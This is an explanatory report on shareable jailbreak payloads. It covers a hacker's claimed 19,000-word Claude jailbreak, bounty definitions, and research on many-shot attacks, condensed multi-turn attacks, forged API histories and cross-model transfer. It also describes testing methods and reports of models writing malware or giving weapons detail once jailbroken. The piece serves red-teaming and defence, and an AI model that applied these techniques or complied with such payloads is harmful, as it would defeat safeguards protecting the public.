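# Portable jailbreak payloads: how shareable attacks on AI models work, and how they are tested, rated, detected and contained

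## What a portable jailbreak payload is

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent, such as writing malware or explaining how to make a weapon. Some jailbreaks depend on a skilled person who steers a conversation for hours. A portable jailbreak payload, by contrast, is a saved block of text that anyone can copy and that reproduces a successful jailbreak when someone supplies it to the model in a new conversation. Working out the attack may take skill and a lot of time, but somebody only has to do it once. Other people can then use the text without understanding why it works.

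### The Freedom Seed

In January 2026 the technology news site Techzine reported a case with most of the typical features of a portable jailbreak payload, and most of the typical problems of evidence. Kevin Zwaan, a hacker who works for the Dutch security firm Q-Cyber, had talked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 into writing malware. It took him about eight hours and 19,000 words of persuasion, in a conversation he named the Freedom Seed. He also claimed that the conversation could be reused. If someone pasted all 19,000 words into new sessions on 100 machines and asked some follow-up questions, he said, "80 of the 100 will become compliant", meaning that the model would do what the user wanted.

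Techzine's reporter read some passages of the conversation and thought they supported Zwaan's account. One of those passages came from a later session, so there is a little outside evidence that the text carried over at least once. Zwaan is the only source for the 80% figure, and he described it as what would happen if someone did this. Techzine reports no log of 100 runs, no list of requests and no rule for deciding when a session counts as compliant.

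At a later talk in The Hague, Zwaan raised his compliance figure to 90%, which he had reached "in consultation with the model itself", according to Marco van der Hoeven's *Dutch ethical hacker jailbreaks Anthropic AI*. This is a poor way to measure compliance, because the model's estimate is another output of the same session, and a text that makes a model agreeable will probably make it agreeable about this too. It is also unclear what the 90% is a share of, since Zwaan said the model still refused a plain request for malware but complied with a reworded one. (He gave a separate 90% figure for the share of people in one of his experiments who accepted manipulated information as true.) The time he needed had also fallen from eight hours to fifteen minutes, but van der Hoeven does not explain whether Zwaan had a shorter text or had become quicker at the conversation.

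Zwaan told Techzine that he had reported the attack to Anthropic, and later complained that the company "completely ignored" him. On the same stage in The Hague, Yuri Bobbert, a professor at Antwerp Management School, recalled hearing at Anthropic about a hack from the Netherlands some months before. If he remembered correctly, someone at the company knew about the attack. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication, and Anthropic appears not to have replied publicly.

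A later case is somewhat better documented. In June 2026 Techzine reviewed the full text of a conversation in which Zwaan got similar results from OpenAI's ChatGPT. His first attempt took about an hour and a half, and later ones took a few minutes. He seems to have become better at holding the conversation himself, since the article describes no saved text that a stranger could paste. The article also introduces a new security-testing service that Q-Cyber sells, so the firm has a commercial interest in its message that built-in safeguards are not enough. None of this makes the January claim false. The conversation with Claude very probably happened and the text probably carried over some of the time, but nobody outside Q-Cyber can say how often.

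### Refusals, context and classifiers

A model's guardrails are mostly not hard-coded in its source code, contrary to what Zwaan told his audience in The Hague. This explains how text alone can be an attack.

A language model computes its text using a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets through training. Part of this is safety training, in which the developer uses examples and feedback to teach the model to decline harmful requests. Refusal is a learned tendency rather than a rule written in code, and it can fail because its strength depends on the text the model is working from. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) starts from the observation that new jailbreak techniques still draw unsafe answers out of conversational models trained to refuse harmful questions.

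A model works from a text called its context, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any documents that someone has added. A session is one conversation, and a new session starts with none of the earlier exchanges. The model's parameters do not change while people chat. When Zwaan closed his eight-hour session, the model was the same as it had been that morning, although Techzine had written of a model that "radicalizes right before your eyes". The session had produced only a transcript. To get the behaviour back, he had to put the transcript back into the context, and only in this sense does a payload "carry" a jailbreak from one place to another.

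Many developers add a second layer of protection around the model using classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs so that the developer can block or review the harmful ones. When Anthropic re-deployed its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it described its safety classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model and "detect and block" dangerous uses. In the same announcement, it defined jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which include both layers. A payload can get past one layer and still be stopped by the other. For example, the model may stop refusing and start to answer, but a classifier may flag the answer as malware and cut it off. Something like this may have happened to Zwaan with ChatGPT, since he says the system threw him out soon after his first success. A claim that a payload "works" can therefore mean either that the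 model stopped refusing or that the user received the harmful output, and a careful report specifies which.

A single-turn attack fits into one message, so it is easy to share, though it may not work for the next person. A multi-turn attack spreads over several exchanges, each building on the model's earlier replies. The attacker adjusts to each reply, backing off when the model resists and then trying again. To share a multi-turn attack, someone has to turn it into a fixed text that works without further adjustment. By Zwaan's account, the Freedom Seed is an incomplete conversion of this kind, since the user still has to ask the right questions after pasting it.

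### The user as attacker, the user as victim

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both use text to make a model misbehave, but they differ in who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the developer's safeguards. A prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, who hides instructions in a web page or an email. The user's AI assistant reads the instructions during an ordinary task and follows them. News reports often use the two terms interchangeably.

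OpenAI (2026) built this distinction into its Safety Bug Bounty, a public scheme it opened in March to pay outsiders who report safety flaws. A third-party prompt injection qualifies if the attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent (an AI system that takes actions such as browsing or sending messages) and causes a harmful action or a leak of the user's sensitive information. The hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI handles some through separate private programmes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, also lists resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to prompt injections as separate results. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra does significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both.

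The same text could in principle be a jailbreak when an attacker pastes it into their own chat and an injection when they plant it in a document that someone else's assistant will read. Developers can try to defend against injections by making the model ignore commands from anyone other than its user. This doesn't help against jailbreaks, because the user is the one giving the commands. The payloads in the rest of this report are jailbreaks unless the text says otherwise.

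### Portable to what?

The term "portable" does not specify what a payload is portable to, and people who argue about whether a given jailbreak is serious often assume different answers.

To count as a payload, a text must at least be portable to fresh sessions, meaning that it jailbreaks the same model again, for the same harmful request, in a new conversation. Otherwise, it is only a transcript of a jailbreak that happened once. In the Freedom Seed story, Zwaan's 80% figure refers to this kind of portability.

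Portability to new harmful requests is a separate property. A payload may get a model to answer one harmful question but fail on others, perhaps because its author tuned it to that one answer. Researchers use the term "universal jailbreak" for a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". In its first biology bounty, in July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to all ten of its test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. A team could have won the smaller prize with ten payloads that each worked in every new session but only on one question, so none of them would have been a universal jailbreak.

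A payload can also be portable to other models, which researchers call transfer. Transfer can be uneven. In a small newsroom test described in Heise online's *New LLM jailbreak*, reporters tried one psychologist's persuasion strategy on three models that are now old. ChatGPT-4 kept refusing, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave partial answers that did not go beyond the basics, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first and then gave way on a large scale. One newsroom's test with a few requests is weak evidence of how often transfer fails in general. A fixed text would probably transfer less well than the reporters' strategy, because a strategy leaves some room to adapt.

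Newer versions of the same product count as other models here. Zwaan told Techzine in January that the more recent Claude Opus 4.5 resisted his attack better than Sonnet 4.5 but was not immune. In June he told Techzine that newer models are easier to jailbreak than older ones because they reason better, which a skilled attacker can exploit. The two remarks are in tension, and neither comes with figures. Developers deliberately try to break this kind of portability. OpenAI re-runs jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against each new model, and says it did so for Astra.

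A payload can have any of the other properties without the rest:

- A text might work in every fresh session and get only one question answered.
- A text might get that one question answered by models from several companies and still be useless for anything else.
- A text might unlock nearly everything on one model, and stop working the day the developer replaces that model.

A jailbreak can also be broad without being a payload. After hours of live conversation, a model may answer almost any request, but the effect may vanish when the session ends because the attack depended on a person adjusting to the replies. According to Zwaan, the Freedom Seed carries over to fresh sessions and covers a fair range of requests. There is almost no public evidence on whether it works on other models. Zwaan says he has manipulated all the major models, with xAI's Grok the easiest and Claude the hardest,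 but he seems to have done it by talking to each of them. Neither outlet reports that he tried the Claude transcript on a rival model.

### The clean-chat test

OpenAI's biology bounties contain the closest thing to a working definition of a portable payload that a large developer has published, and payouts depend on how it is worded.

The July 2025 terms, which covered only the ChatGPT agent, required one universal jailbreaking prompt that would get all ten biology and chemistry questions answered "from a clean chat". OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and the clean chat when it moved the challenge to a new model that September. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had reduced the number of questions to five. It offered $25,000 to the first entrant to clear them all with a prompt that worked "from a clean chat without prompting moderation".

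In that phrase, "one" and "universal" rule out a separate trick for each question. A clean chat is a fresh session, so the entrant cannot prepare the model with earlier messages. "Without prompting moderation" means, in effect, that the attempt must not set off the surrounding safeguards, so an answer that a classifier catches does not count. The programme also accepted GPT-5.5 attempts only in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding tool. This limit matters because the same model in another application may have different standing instructions in its context and different classifiers around it.

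The Freedom Seed, as Zwaan describes it, might not pass OpenAI's test, because it needs follow-up questions after the initial paste and OpenAI asks for a single prompt. OpenAI also judges entries by whether the model answered questions chosen in advance, which is much firmer evidence than the model's own opinion of whether it complied.

The published criterion sets no success rate. OpenAI asks for 50% reproducibility from people who report prompt injections, but the April terms do not specify whether a jailbreaking prompt that clears all five questions on one attempt in ten would win. OpenAI may well have a rule for this that it shares only with participants. The criterion also does not test whether a prompt works on other models, because only one model is in scope. Outsiders cannot learn from the programme how many such payloads exist or what they look like, because the non-disclosure agreement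 covers all prompts, completions and findings.

The latest public terms appear to be those of July 9, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on July 27, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. The announcement refers to defeating a "predefined biosafety challenge" and does not repeat the clean-chat wording, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI has dropped that requirement. OpenAI promised to tell its researchers about later changes in scope, so it is unclear from the public terms whether Astra is now included.

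### What "one-click" does and does not mean

People sometimes call this kind of payload a "one-click" jailbreak, which is a fair description of the user's effort. Zwaan spent eight hours on the first session, but someone with his transcript would spend about a minute pasting it and a little longer asking questions. Because reuse takes so little effort, people can also trade or sell these attacks, as a later section describes.

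The term "one-click" does not indicate how reliably a text works. A text that works one time in twenty still qualifies, because each try takes a single paste. The section on reproduction covers how testers measure reliability and how much the result depends on the choice of requests and grader.

Portability also doesn't measure harm. OpenAI's public bounty rejects jailbreaks that only make the model use rude language or return information anyone could easily find with a search engine. Such a jailbreak could be perfectly portable and take one click, yet do no harm. A payload that needs a dozen fiddly steps would be serious if it reliably gave a novice real help with a biological weapon.

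Zwaan's largest claim confuses how easy the payload is to copy with how much harm it can do. He asked his audience in The Hague to imagine ten thousand virtual machines, each with its own copy of the Freedom Seed, and concluded that he could manipulate every election on Earth from his living room. Copying the text ten thousand times is easy, but each paste affects only the session that receives it, and all of those sessions would be his. Claude would be unchanged for everyone else. To influence even one voter, he would still need a way to get the output to them, which the payload does not provide.

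## Why a long attack can be reduced to text that works in a new session

A transcript can restart a jailbreak because a chat model works out each reply from its context and keeps no other record of how the conversation has gone. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as

*rₜ* = *M*(*qₜ* | *Hₜ₋₁*)

Here *qₜ* is the user's message at turn *t*, *rₜ* is the reply, and *Hₜ₋₁* is the history of all earlier messages and replies. *M* is the model, which has no subscript because its parameters don't change between turns.

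Everything an attacker achieves over a long conversation must therefore be in the history. Early messages may set up a harmless-looking situation, and the model may accept part of it or write something that makes a later refusal less likely. If someone restored exactly that history in a new session, the model would be as likely to comply with the next request as it was at the end of the original session, even if the history first built up over eight hours and was now supplied all at once.

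### What a copied transcript leaves out

In practice, nobody outside the developer can restore exactly the same context, because a chat window shows only part of what the model receives. It usually doesn't show the developer's standing instructions (system instructions), which the developer can change overnight.

Some assistants also store facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. An attack that worked for someone whose stored memory describes them as a security researcher might fail for someone else who pastes the same text. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens.

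Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and the product may hide it or show only a summary. A copied transcript then contains the model's replies without the full reasoning behind them. This omission matters only if the product kept the reasoning in the context for later turns, which not all products do.

Because of random sampling, the same context can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. A model outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one token at random. Turning the randomness down does not entirely remove it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) note in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that two versions of GPT-4 gave varying answers even at the setting that is supposed to always pick the likeliest token.

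A transcript does preserve lucky replies, though. If the model happened to give an unusually compliant reply in the fourth exchange and the attacker built on it, that reply is now a fixed part of the text. Only the replies after the paste still depend on chance.

Finally, a transcript cannot hold the model itself, so an update to *M* can spoil its effect.

### Learning from examples in the context

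The formula explains why a transcript could work, but not why text in the context can outweigh safety training. Part of the reason is probably in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its context without any change to its parameters. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations. The model then translates the next English word into French without being told to.

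In 2024 Anthropic showed that the same ability works with harmful examples. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, placed invented exchanges, in which an assistant answered harmful questions, ahead of the question they wanted answered. Five such examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 jailbroke it consistently. The effect followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | *n* examples)] = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

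The left-hand side measures how unlikely a harmful reply is, and it approaches zero as the reply becomes certain. *C* sets the starting level, *α* sets how fast the curve falls as the number of examples *n* grows, and *K* is a floor. When *K* is close to zero, every doubling of *n* cuts the left-hand side by the same proportion, which would be about 13% if *α* were 0.2.

The team found the same kind of power law when models learned harmless tasks from examples, and took this as evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, developers cannot simply remove the weakness, because users rely on the same ability when they give a model examples of what they want. Safety training shifted the starting level but did not reduce *α*, so attackers needed more examples but could still succeed. Anthropic had more success with methods that classify and modify the prompt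 before it reaches the model. The company's own account of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that one of these methods cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

Those results are more than two years old, and parts of them no longer hold. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on examples of the attack followed by proper refusals. This flattened the slope and, on some test sets, removed the downward trend altogether. But the model's short context window limited their tests to 48 examples. On one test set, they estimated that jailbreaks would return at around 256 examples, about four times as much text as the model can take.

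*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) also reports evidence from a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form succeeded 0% of the time, but the same harmful content succeeded 58% of the time when the researchers presented the task differently. OpenAI seems to have trained the model to resist the best-known form of the attack, but not other ways of teaching it harmful behavior through its context.

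In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how such an attack changes a model's representation of a single harmful question, meaning the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. In two small open-weight models, the representation started out among those of harmful requests and moved step by step towards those of harmless ones as the number of examples before the question rose from one to sixteen. The team argues that each example shifts the representation roughly as a training step on that example would, except that the effect lasts only while the example is in the context. They call the two processes equivalent, which is too strong, because their derivation is an approximation that holds only for small steps. Based on this comparison, they propose adding a single example of a refusal, which pushes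 the representation back towards those of harmful requests and, by their account, substantially reduces the attack's success.

None of these experiments tested eight hours of persuasion, which differs from a list of invented answers. But a transcript of a successful jailbreak contains many replies in which the model went along with the user, and in-context learning probably plays some part in making the next reply similar.

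### Full transcripts, condensed messages and templates

People who want to share an attack can save it in several forms, and each form gives something up. A full transcript keeps both sides of the conversation in order, including the replies in which the model complied. It is long, and much of it may concern the one request that the original attacker was pursuing. A condensed single message keeps the attacker's side and drops the model's replies. It is easier to share, but any step that relied on an earlier reply now refers to something that isn't there. A reusable template keeps only the general framing, with a gap for whatever the next user wants to ask. It is the most flexible, but it loses whatever the original conversation did to prepare the model for a particular request. (The next section covers a study of templates on 23 models.)

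Once a long attack has succeeded, much of the conversation may be unnecessary for repeating it. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took successful attacks by two automated systems, deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest unchanged in a new session, where the model wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest run of final messages that achieved as much as the original attack. For attacks of three or more turns, this run averaged between 50% and 60% of the attacker's messages. For more than half of the two-turn attacks, the last message was enough on its own.

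The attacker may still have needed the model's answers to the early messages to find the later ones. The measure may also slightly overstate how much can be cut, because it picks the shortest of several replays that worked, and a short replay can work by luck. None of these attacks was longer than five turns, so they are a poor guide to how far anyone could trim the 19,000-word Freedom Seed.

Removing old history can even help an attacker. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues took failed attacks, returned to the point where each had come closest to success, and continued for five more turns. With the full history up to that point, the success rate of one of the two attack systems rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points across six models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate rose by 17.4 points when the team kept only the messages needed to reach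 that point. Old refusals in the history may have made further refusals more likely, as in-context learning would predict.

### What happened when researchers condensed 537 attacks

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested condensing most directly in *M2S*, also available as a preprint titled *One-Shot is Enough*. They took 537 conversations in which professional testers had jailbroken a model over several turns, and used three fixed rules to turn the user's side of each into a single message, leaving out the model's replies. They then ran the originals and the condensed versions on four models.

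A version of GPT-4o graded each final answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help with the harmful request. A score of 0.25 or more counted as a success. The team chose this threshold because it best matched the judgements of two human safety experts.

| Model | Original conversation | Each condensed version alone | Best of the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
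| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline range of 70.6% to 95.9% comes from the last column. That comparison favors the condensed attack, which gets three attempts while the original gets one. With one attempt each, condensing raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six. On two further collections of conversations, a single condensed version did better than the original in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in six. Condensing clearly doesn't ruin most attacks, but the evidence that it improves them is mixed.

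Under a stricter standard, where only a perfect score of 1 counts as a success, single condensed versions of the 537 conversations did worse than the originals in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the share of perfect scores fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. The condensed messages often still got some harmful content out of the model, but they less often got answers that the grader rated as most harmful. Ha and colleagues ran each model only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise.

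Some attacks failed completely once condensed, with scores falling from at least 0.75 to zero. The team argues that these attacks depended on the back-and-forth. One tactic, for example, tells the model to carry on from a refusal it has just given, which makes little sense when the message contains no refusal. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on very few cases. Of the 18 attacks that used this tactic, only one collapsed in this way, and two rose from zero to at least 0.75. Attacks built on an invented moral dilemma are also on the list of tactics that suffer from condensing, but of 77 such attacks, four collapsed and 13 improved sharply.

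### Whether the conversation or the number of attempts does the work

The condensed attack gets three attempts, and an attacker in a multi-turn jailbreak also gets many chances at a lucky reply, through many turns and the option to start again after a failure. The number of tries may therefore matter more than the conversation. If so, a saved payload would lose very little effectiveness, because anyone can paste it again.

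Zhang and colleagues ran five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's usual settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts. Under the tighter limits, success rates against GPT-5 fell from 35.2% to 15.1% for the ActorBreaker attack and from 56.6% to 31.8% for X-Teaming, but stayed at about 24% for Crescendo. Repeated attempts therefore accounted for much of the success of ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, but almost none of Crescendo's.

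The choice of grader mattered at least as much. One attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% with its own grader, but 17.6% when three graders all had to agree.

When Zhang and colleagues held the number of exchanges and the graders constant, Crescendo and X-Teaming did better than the other three attacks on all four models tested. Those two base each message on the model's previous reply. The other three use messages planned in advance, although they can reword one that fails. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adjusting to the replies may explain the difference, which would mean that the conversation contributes something beyond extra attempts. A saved payload loses that advantage because adjusting it takes some skill, but its user can still try it as often as the service allows.

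### When the user supplies the history

The attacks described so far require the attacker to talk the model into complying at least once. But if the model depends only on the history it receives, someone could make up a history in which it had already complied. Many services allow this. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) reports that most providers do not store conversations for developers who use their programming interface (API). Instead, the developer's software sends the whole conversation with each request, and the service generally accepts the assistant's messages as genuine. This design makes a service easier to run at scale, but it also lets the sender change what the model supposedly said.

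Microsoft tried an attack of this kind on models from several companies, with up to five attempts at each of 11 tasks, and found that it worked on most leading systems. ChatGPT and Microsoft's own Copilot were not vulnerable, because they keep the conversation on their servers. Microsoft recommends that other providers do the same, or attach a cryptographic signature to each history so they can detect changes when it comes back. Neither remedy helps much with an open-weight model, because whoever runs it controls the whole system. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends the signature idea to a chain of cryptographic records that links each state of a conversation to the authorised step that produced it.

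A signature shows that a history is the one the server stored, but it doesn't stop someone from pasting a transcript into the message box as ordinary text. When a user pastes in a 19,000-word transcript, the server accurately records it as a message from that user, so nothing has been forged. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), which proposes a system for checking the integrity of conversation histories, states this limit: its checks can establish that the content is what the system stored, but not that the content is true.

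Pasting a transcript may still be weaker than forging a history. Chat models receive text with hidden labels that mark who wrote each part, and they are trained to treat the parts differently. A forged history puts the assistant's label on the compliant replies, while a pasted transcript leaves them inside the user's message. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much protection this gives. When Ackerman and Panickssery stripped the genuine labels from attack texts, leaving only imitations, Llama 3.1 8B stopped giving harmful answers on three of their four test sets, even without extra training. But when Anil and colleagues changed the labels in their attacks on Claude 2.0, the attacks became, if anything, more effective. They suspect this was because the unfamiliar format was less like the model's safety training data.

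### Why some attacks work on other models

A payload's author usually develops it against one model, and it often fails on a model with different parameters, such as one from another company. When it does work, one explanation is that the two models represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that gets a harmful request past one model's training has much the same effect on the other. Another is that the models had similar training, for example because one company released both or one learned from the other's answers.

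Angell and colleagues tested the first explanation on 20 open-weight models from three families. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. To measure how similar two models were, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and checked whether the same prompts had similar internal representations in each. Because these prompts were harmless, the measure did not depend on what the models had learned about refusing.

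When two models were very similar by this measure, an attack's strength on one always predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. Results varied for dissimilar models, and some dissimilar pairs still had many attacks in common. Similarity may therefore be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The comparison measures how well strength on one model predicts success on another, not what share of payloads will transfer.

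To go beyond correlation, the team ran a second experiment in which they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, using three pairs of models from different families. This made the imitator's representations more like the original's. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the original, although the imitator's training included none of the original's answers to harmful questions.

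Angell and colleagues take this as support for shared representations, but it supports the similar-training explanation just as well, because the intervention made two models' training more similar. I doubt that the two explanations are rivals, since similar training is one way models come to share representations. The researchers cite a hypothesis that models also come to share them without similar training, because all large models are learning to describe the same world. If this is right, attacks should transfer between different companies' models more often as models improve. If transfer depends mostly on common training data or copied answers, it should stay concentrated among closely related models.

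The clearest failures come from attacks that use images instead of text, and neither explanation easily accounts for them. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes attempts to make images that would jailbreak models that can process them.

In one test, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks* used four nearly identical models, built from the same components and trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of them produced harmful and useful answers about 87.5% of the time on that model. On the other three, it raised the rate from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An image made to attack one model partway through its training stopped working on later versions of the same model, even though the training data had not changed.

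Closely related training was therefore not enough for reliable transfer, probably because a computer had finely adjusted these images to suit one set of parameters. Even a small change in those parameters could stop the images from working. A payload written in ordinary language is less finely tuned and may still work after more changes, as many of the text attacks in the 20-model study did. But Angell and colleagues used only single messages, so their results are weak evidence about long transcripts. A transcript also contains one model's replies, which another model might not readily continue from.

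## Testing whether a payload reproduces

Suppose a developer's security team receives a payload and a claim that it jailbreaks the company's newest model four times out of five. The team has to find out whether this is true, for which harmful requests, and whether the answers would help a criminal. Much of the work is ruling out other explanations. The model might have answered those requests without the payload, or the grader might have mistaken a polite evasion for help.

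### Setting up the test

Testers should work for the developer or have its permission, because a successful test produces real harmful answers. They should also limit who can read the payload and the answers, since most colleagues only need a reference number and the results. These limits needn't stop outsiders from checking the work. For *The Missing Compliance Class*, a study of how graders go wrong, Bin Safi (2026) published the labels, grading instructions and scripts for thousands of model responses, but none of the responses.

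Before the first run, testers record the exact model version, the standing instructions, the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning the model may do and which classifiers are active. They also set the rule for counting a success and the number of runs, because otherwise they might be tempted to stop while the results look good.

Small omissions in this record can change the result a lot. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild published attacks as working code. Five of these attacks succeeded 66.5% of the time on average when the agents had only the text of the papers, and 86.3% when they could also consult the original code. The papers themselves had reported an average of 77.0%. The code mostly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default settings, message formats and what to do after a failed attempt. A bug report that contains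 only a payload and a model name leaves the next tester without these details.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommends running attacks under both baseline and adversarial conditions, always in fresh sessions. Testers send each harmful request once on its own and once with the payload, so they can tell what the payload adds. The MLCommons method covers only single messages. If a payload needs follow-up questions, as the Freedom Seed reportedly does, testers also need a fixed script for those questions, or the test will partly measure the skill of the person asking.

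The test requests should include some that the payload's author did not use while developing it. They should also come from more than one source, because the choice of requests affects the result. In one of Bin Safi's comparisons, a model did not refuse in 58.1% of cases with requests from one public collection and 42.8% with requests from another. Part of the gap came from the mix of topics, and the 11.4 points that remained after adjusting for it could have been due to chance.

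Next, the testers try the payload on other models, including older and newer versions of the same product. Relevant experts read a sample of the answers. The whole test is worth repeating whenever the developer updates the model or its classifiers, which is only practical if the team kept a good record of the first test.

### What 80 successes out of 100 can tell us

Suppose that Zwaan had really run his 100 sessions and that 80 of them had complied. Another 100 sessions would probably give a slightly different count, so the true success rate might not be 80%. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to give a range of plausible true rates. For an observed share *p* in *n* sessions, its two ends are

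[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 100, the middle of the range is 0.789 and each end is 0.078 away from it, which gives about 71% to 87%. If the count had been 16 out of 20, which is also 80%, the range would have been 58% to 92%.

The formula assumes that the sessions are independent, and in jailbreak tests they often aren't. Suppose the team ran ten requests ten times each, and eight worked every time while the other two never did. That is also 80 successes out of 100, but the team has tested only ten requests. For harmful requests in general, the right interval for the payload's success rate is the one for eight out of ten, which runs from 49% to 94%. Repeating the same ten requests another thousand times would not narrow it. Reporting the results for each request is therefore better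 than reporting a single pooled percentage.

A low success rate is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the user can paste the text again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 20% success rate and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The formula also depends on attempts being independent. An average of 20% could mean that every request works on one paste in five, in which case the formula holds. It could also mean that one request in five always works and the rest never do, so someone with a particular request in mind gains nothing from pasting five times. Repeats also help less if the model's settings make it give almost the same answer each time, or if the developer suspends the account after the second flagged attempt. But an attacker who rewords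 the request after each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. Testers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring success after different numbers of attempts, as *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) does.

### One template on 23 models

In 2026 an independent researcher published a test that follows much of this procedure. The payload was a reusable template that the researcher had adapted in two or three hours from a tool built for safety research. The researcher has not released the template, but tried to report it to all the affected developers.

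The test used 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researcher sent the requests, both alone and inside the template, to 23 models from seven providers. If a model's reasoning setting could be changed, the researcher ran the test once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set high. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers from 0 to 1 using StrongREJECT, a published scoring guide that gives higher scores to specific and convincing help. Only a score of 1 counted as a success, a much stricter rule than Ha and colleagues' usual one.

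Without any adjustment for individual models, the template succeeded on 84% to 100% of the requests on the nine most vulnerable models. One of these, the older Anthropic model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, complied with all 179 requests, while three newer Anthropic models (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5) complied with none. The research group FAR.AI has also found large differences between developers.

The researcher thinks that Anthropic's newer models resisted because of better safety training combined with classifiers. An outsider can't easily separate the two, but there is a clue in the empty replies. About half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet came back with no text at all, which suggests that a classifier stopped them. None of the requests to Haiku did, so Haiku may have done its own refusing. (A classifier could also send a short refusal message, which would look the same from outside.)

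The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 179 requests succeeded. The Wilson interval for this result extends to about 2%. If the rate were 2% and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of at least one success. The test provides no evidence that the rate is that high, but 179 requests are too few to rule it out.

Letting the models reason before they answered had mixed effects:

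| Model | Success with little or no reasoning | Success with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |

Reasoning can help a model recognize an attack, but some models apparently don't use it that way. Kimi K3 explicitly identified the text as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning traces. The Gemini 2.5 models seem to have accepted the template immediately and used the extra reasoning to add harmful detail.

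Gemini, Grok and Kimi models answered a fair number of the requests without the template, so their success rates overstate the template's effect. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the plain requests, nearly always describing the information as well-documented public knowledge. It answered none of them inside the template, so for that model the payload worked worse than asking directly.

An expert biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but the reviewer judged that the answers contained extensive, actionable detail on topics with a particularly high risk of misuse. This review is much better evidence of harm than a grader's score, but it covered only some of the answers from two model families and did not cover the chemical, nuclear or cyber answers.

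The published success rates come from single runs of the 179 requests. They measure how many requests the template worked on, but not whether a request that worked once would work again in the next session. A 20% rate for Kimi K3 is consistent with either situation described above, the one where five attempts help a lot or the one where they don't help at all.

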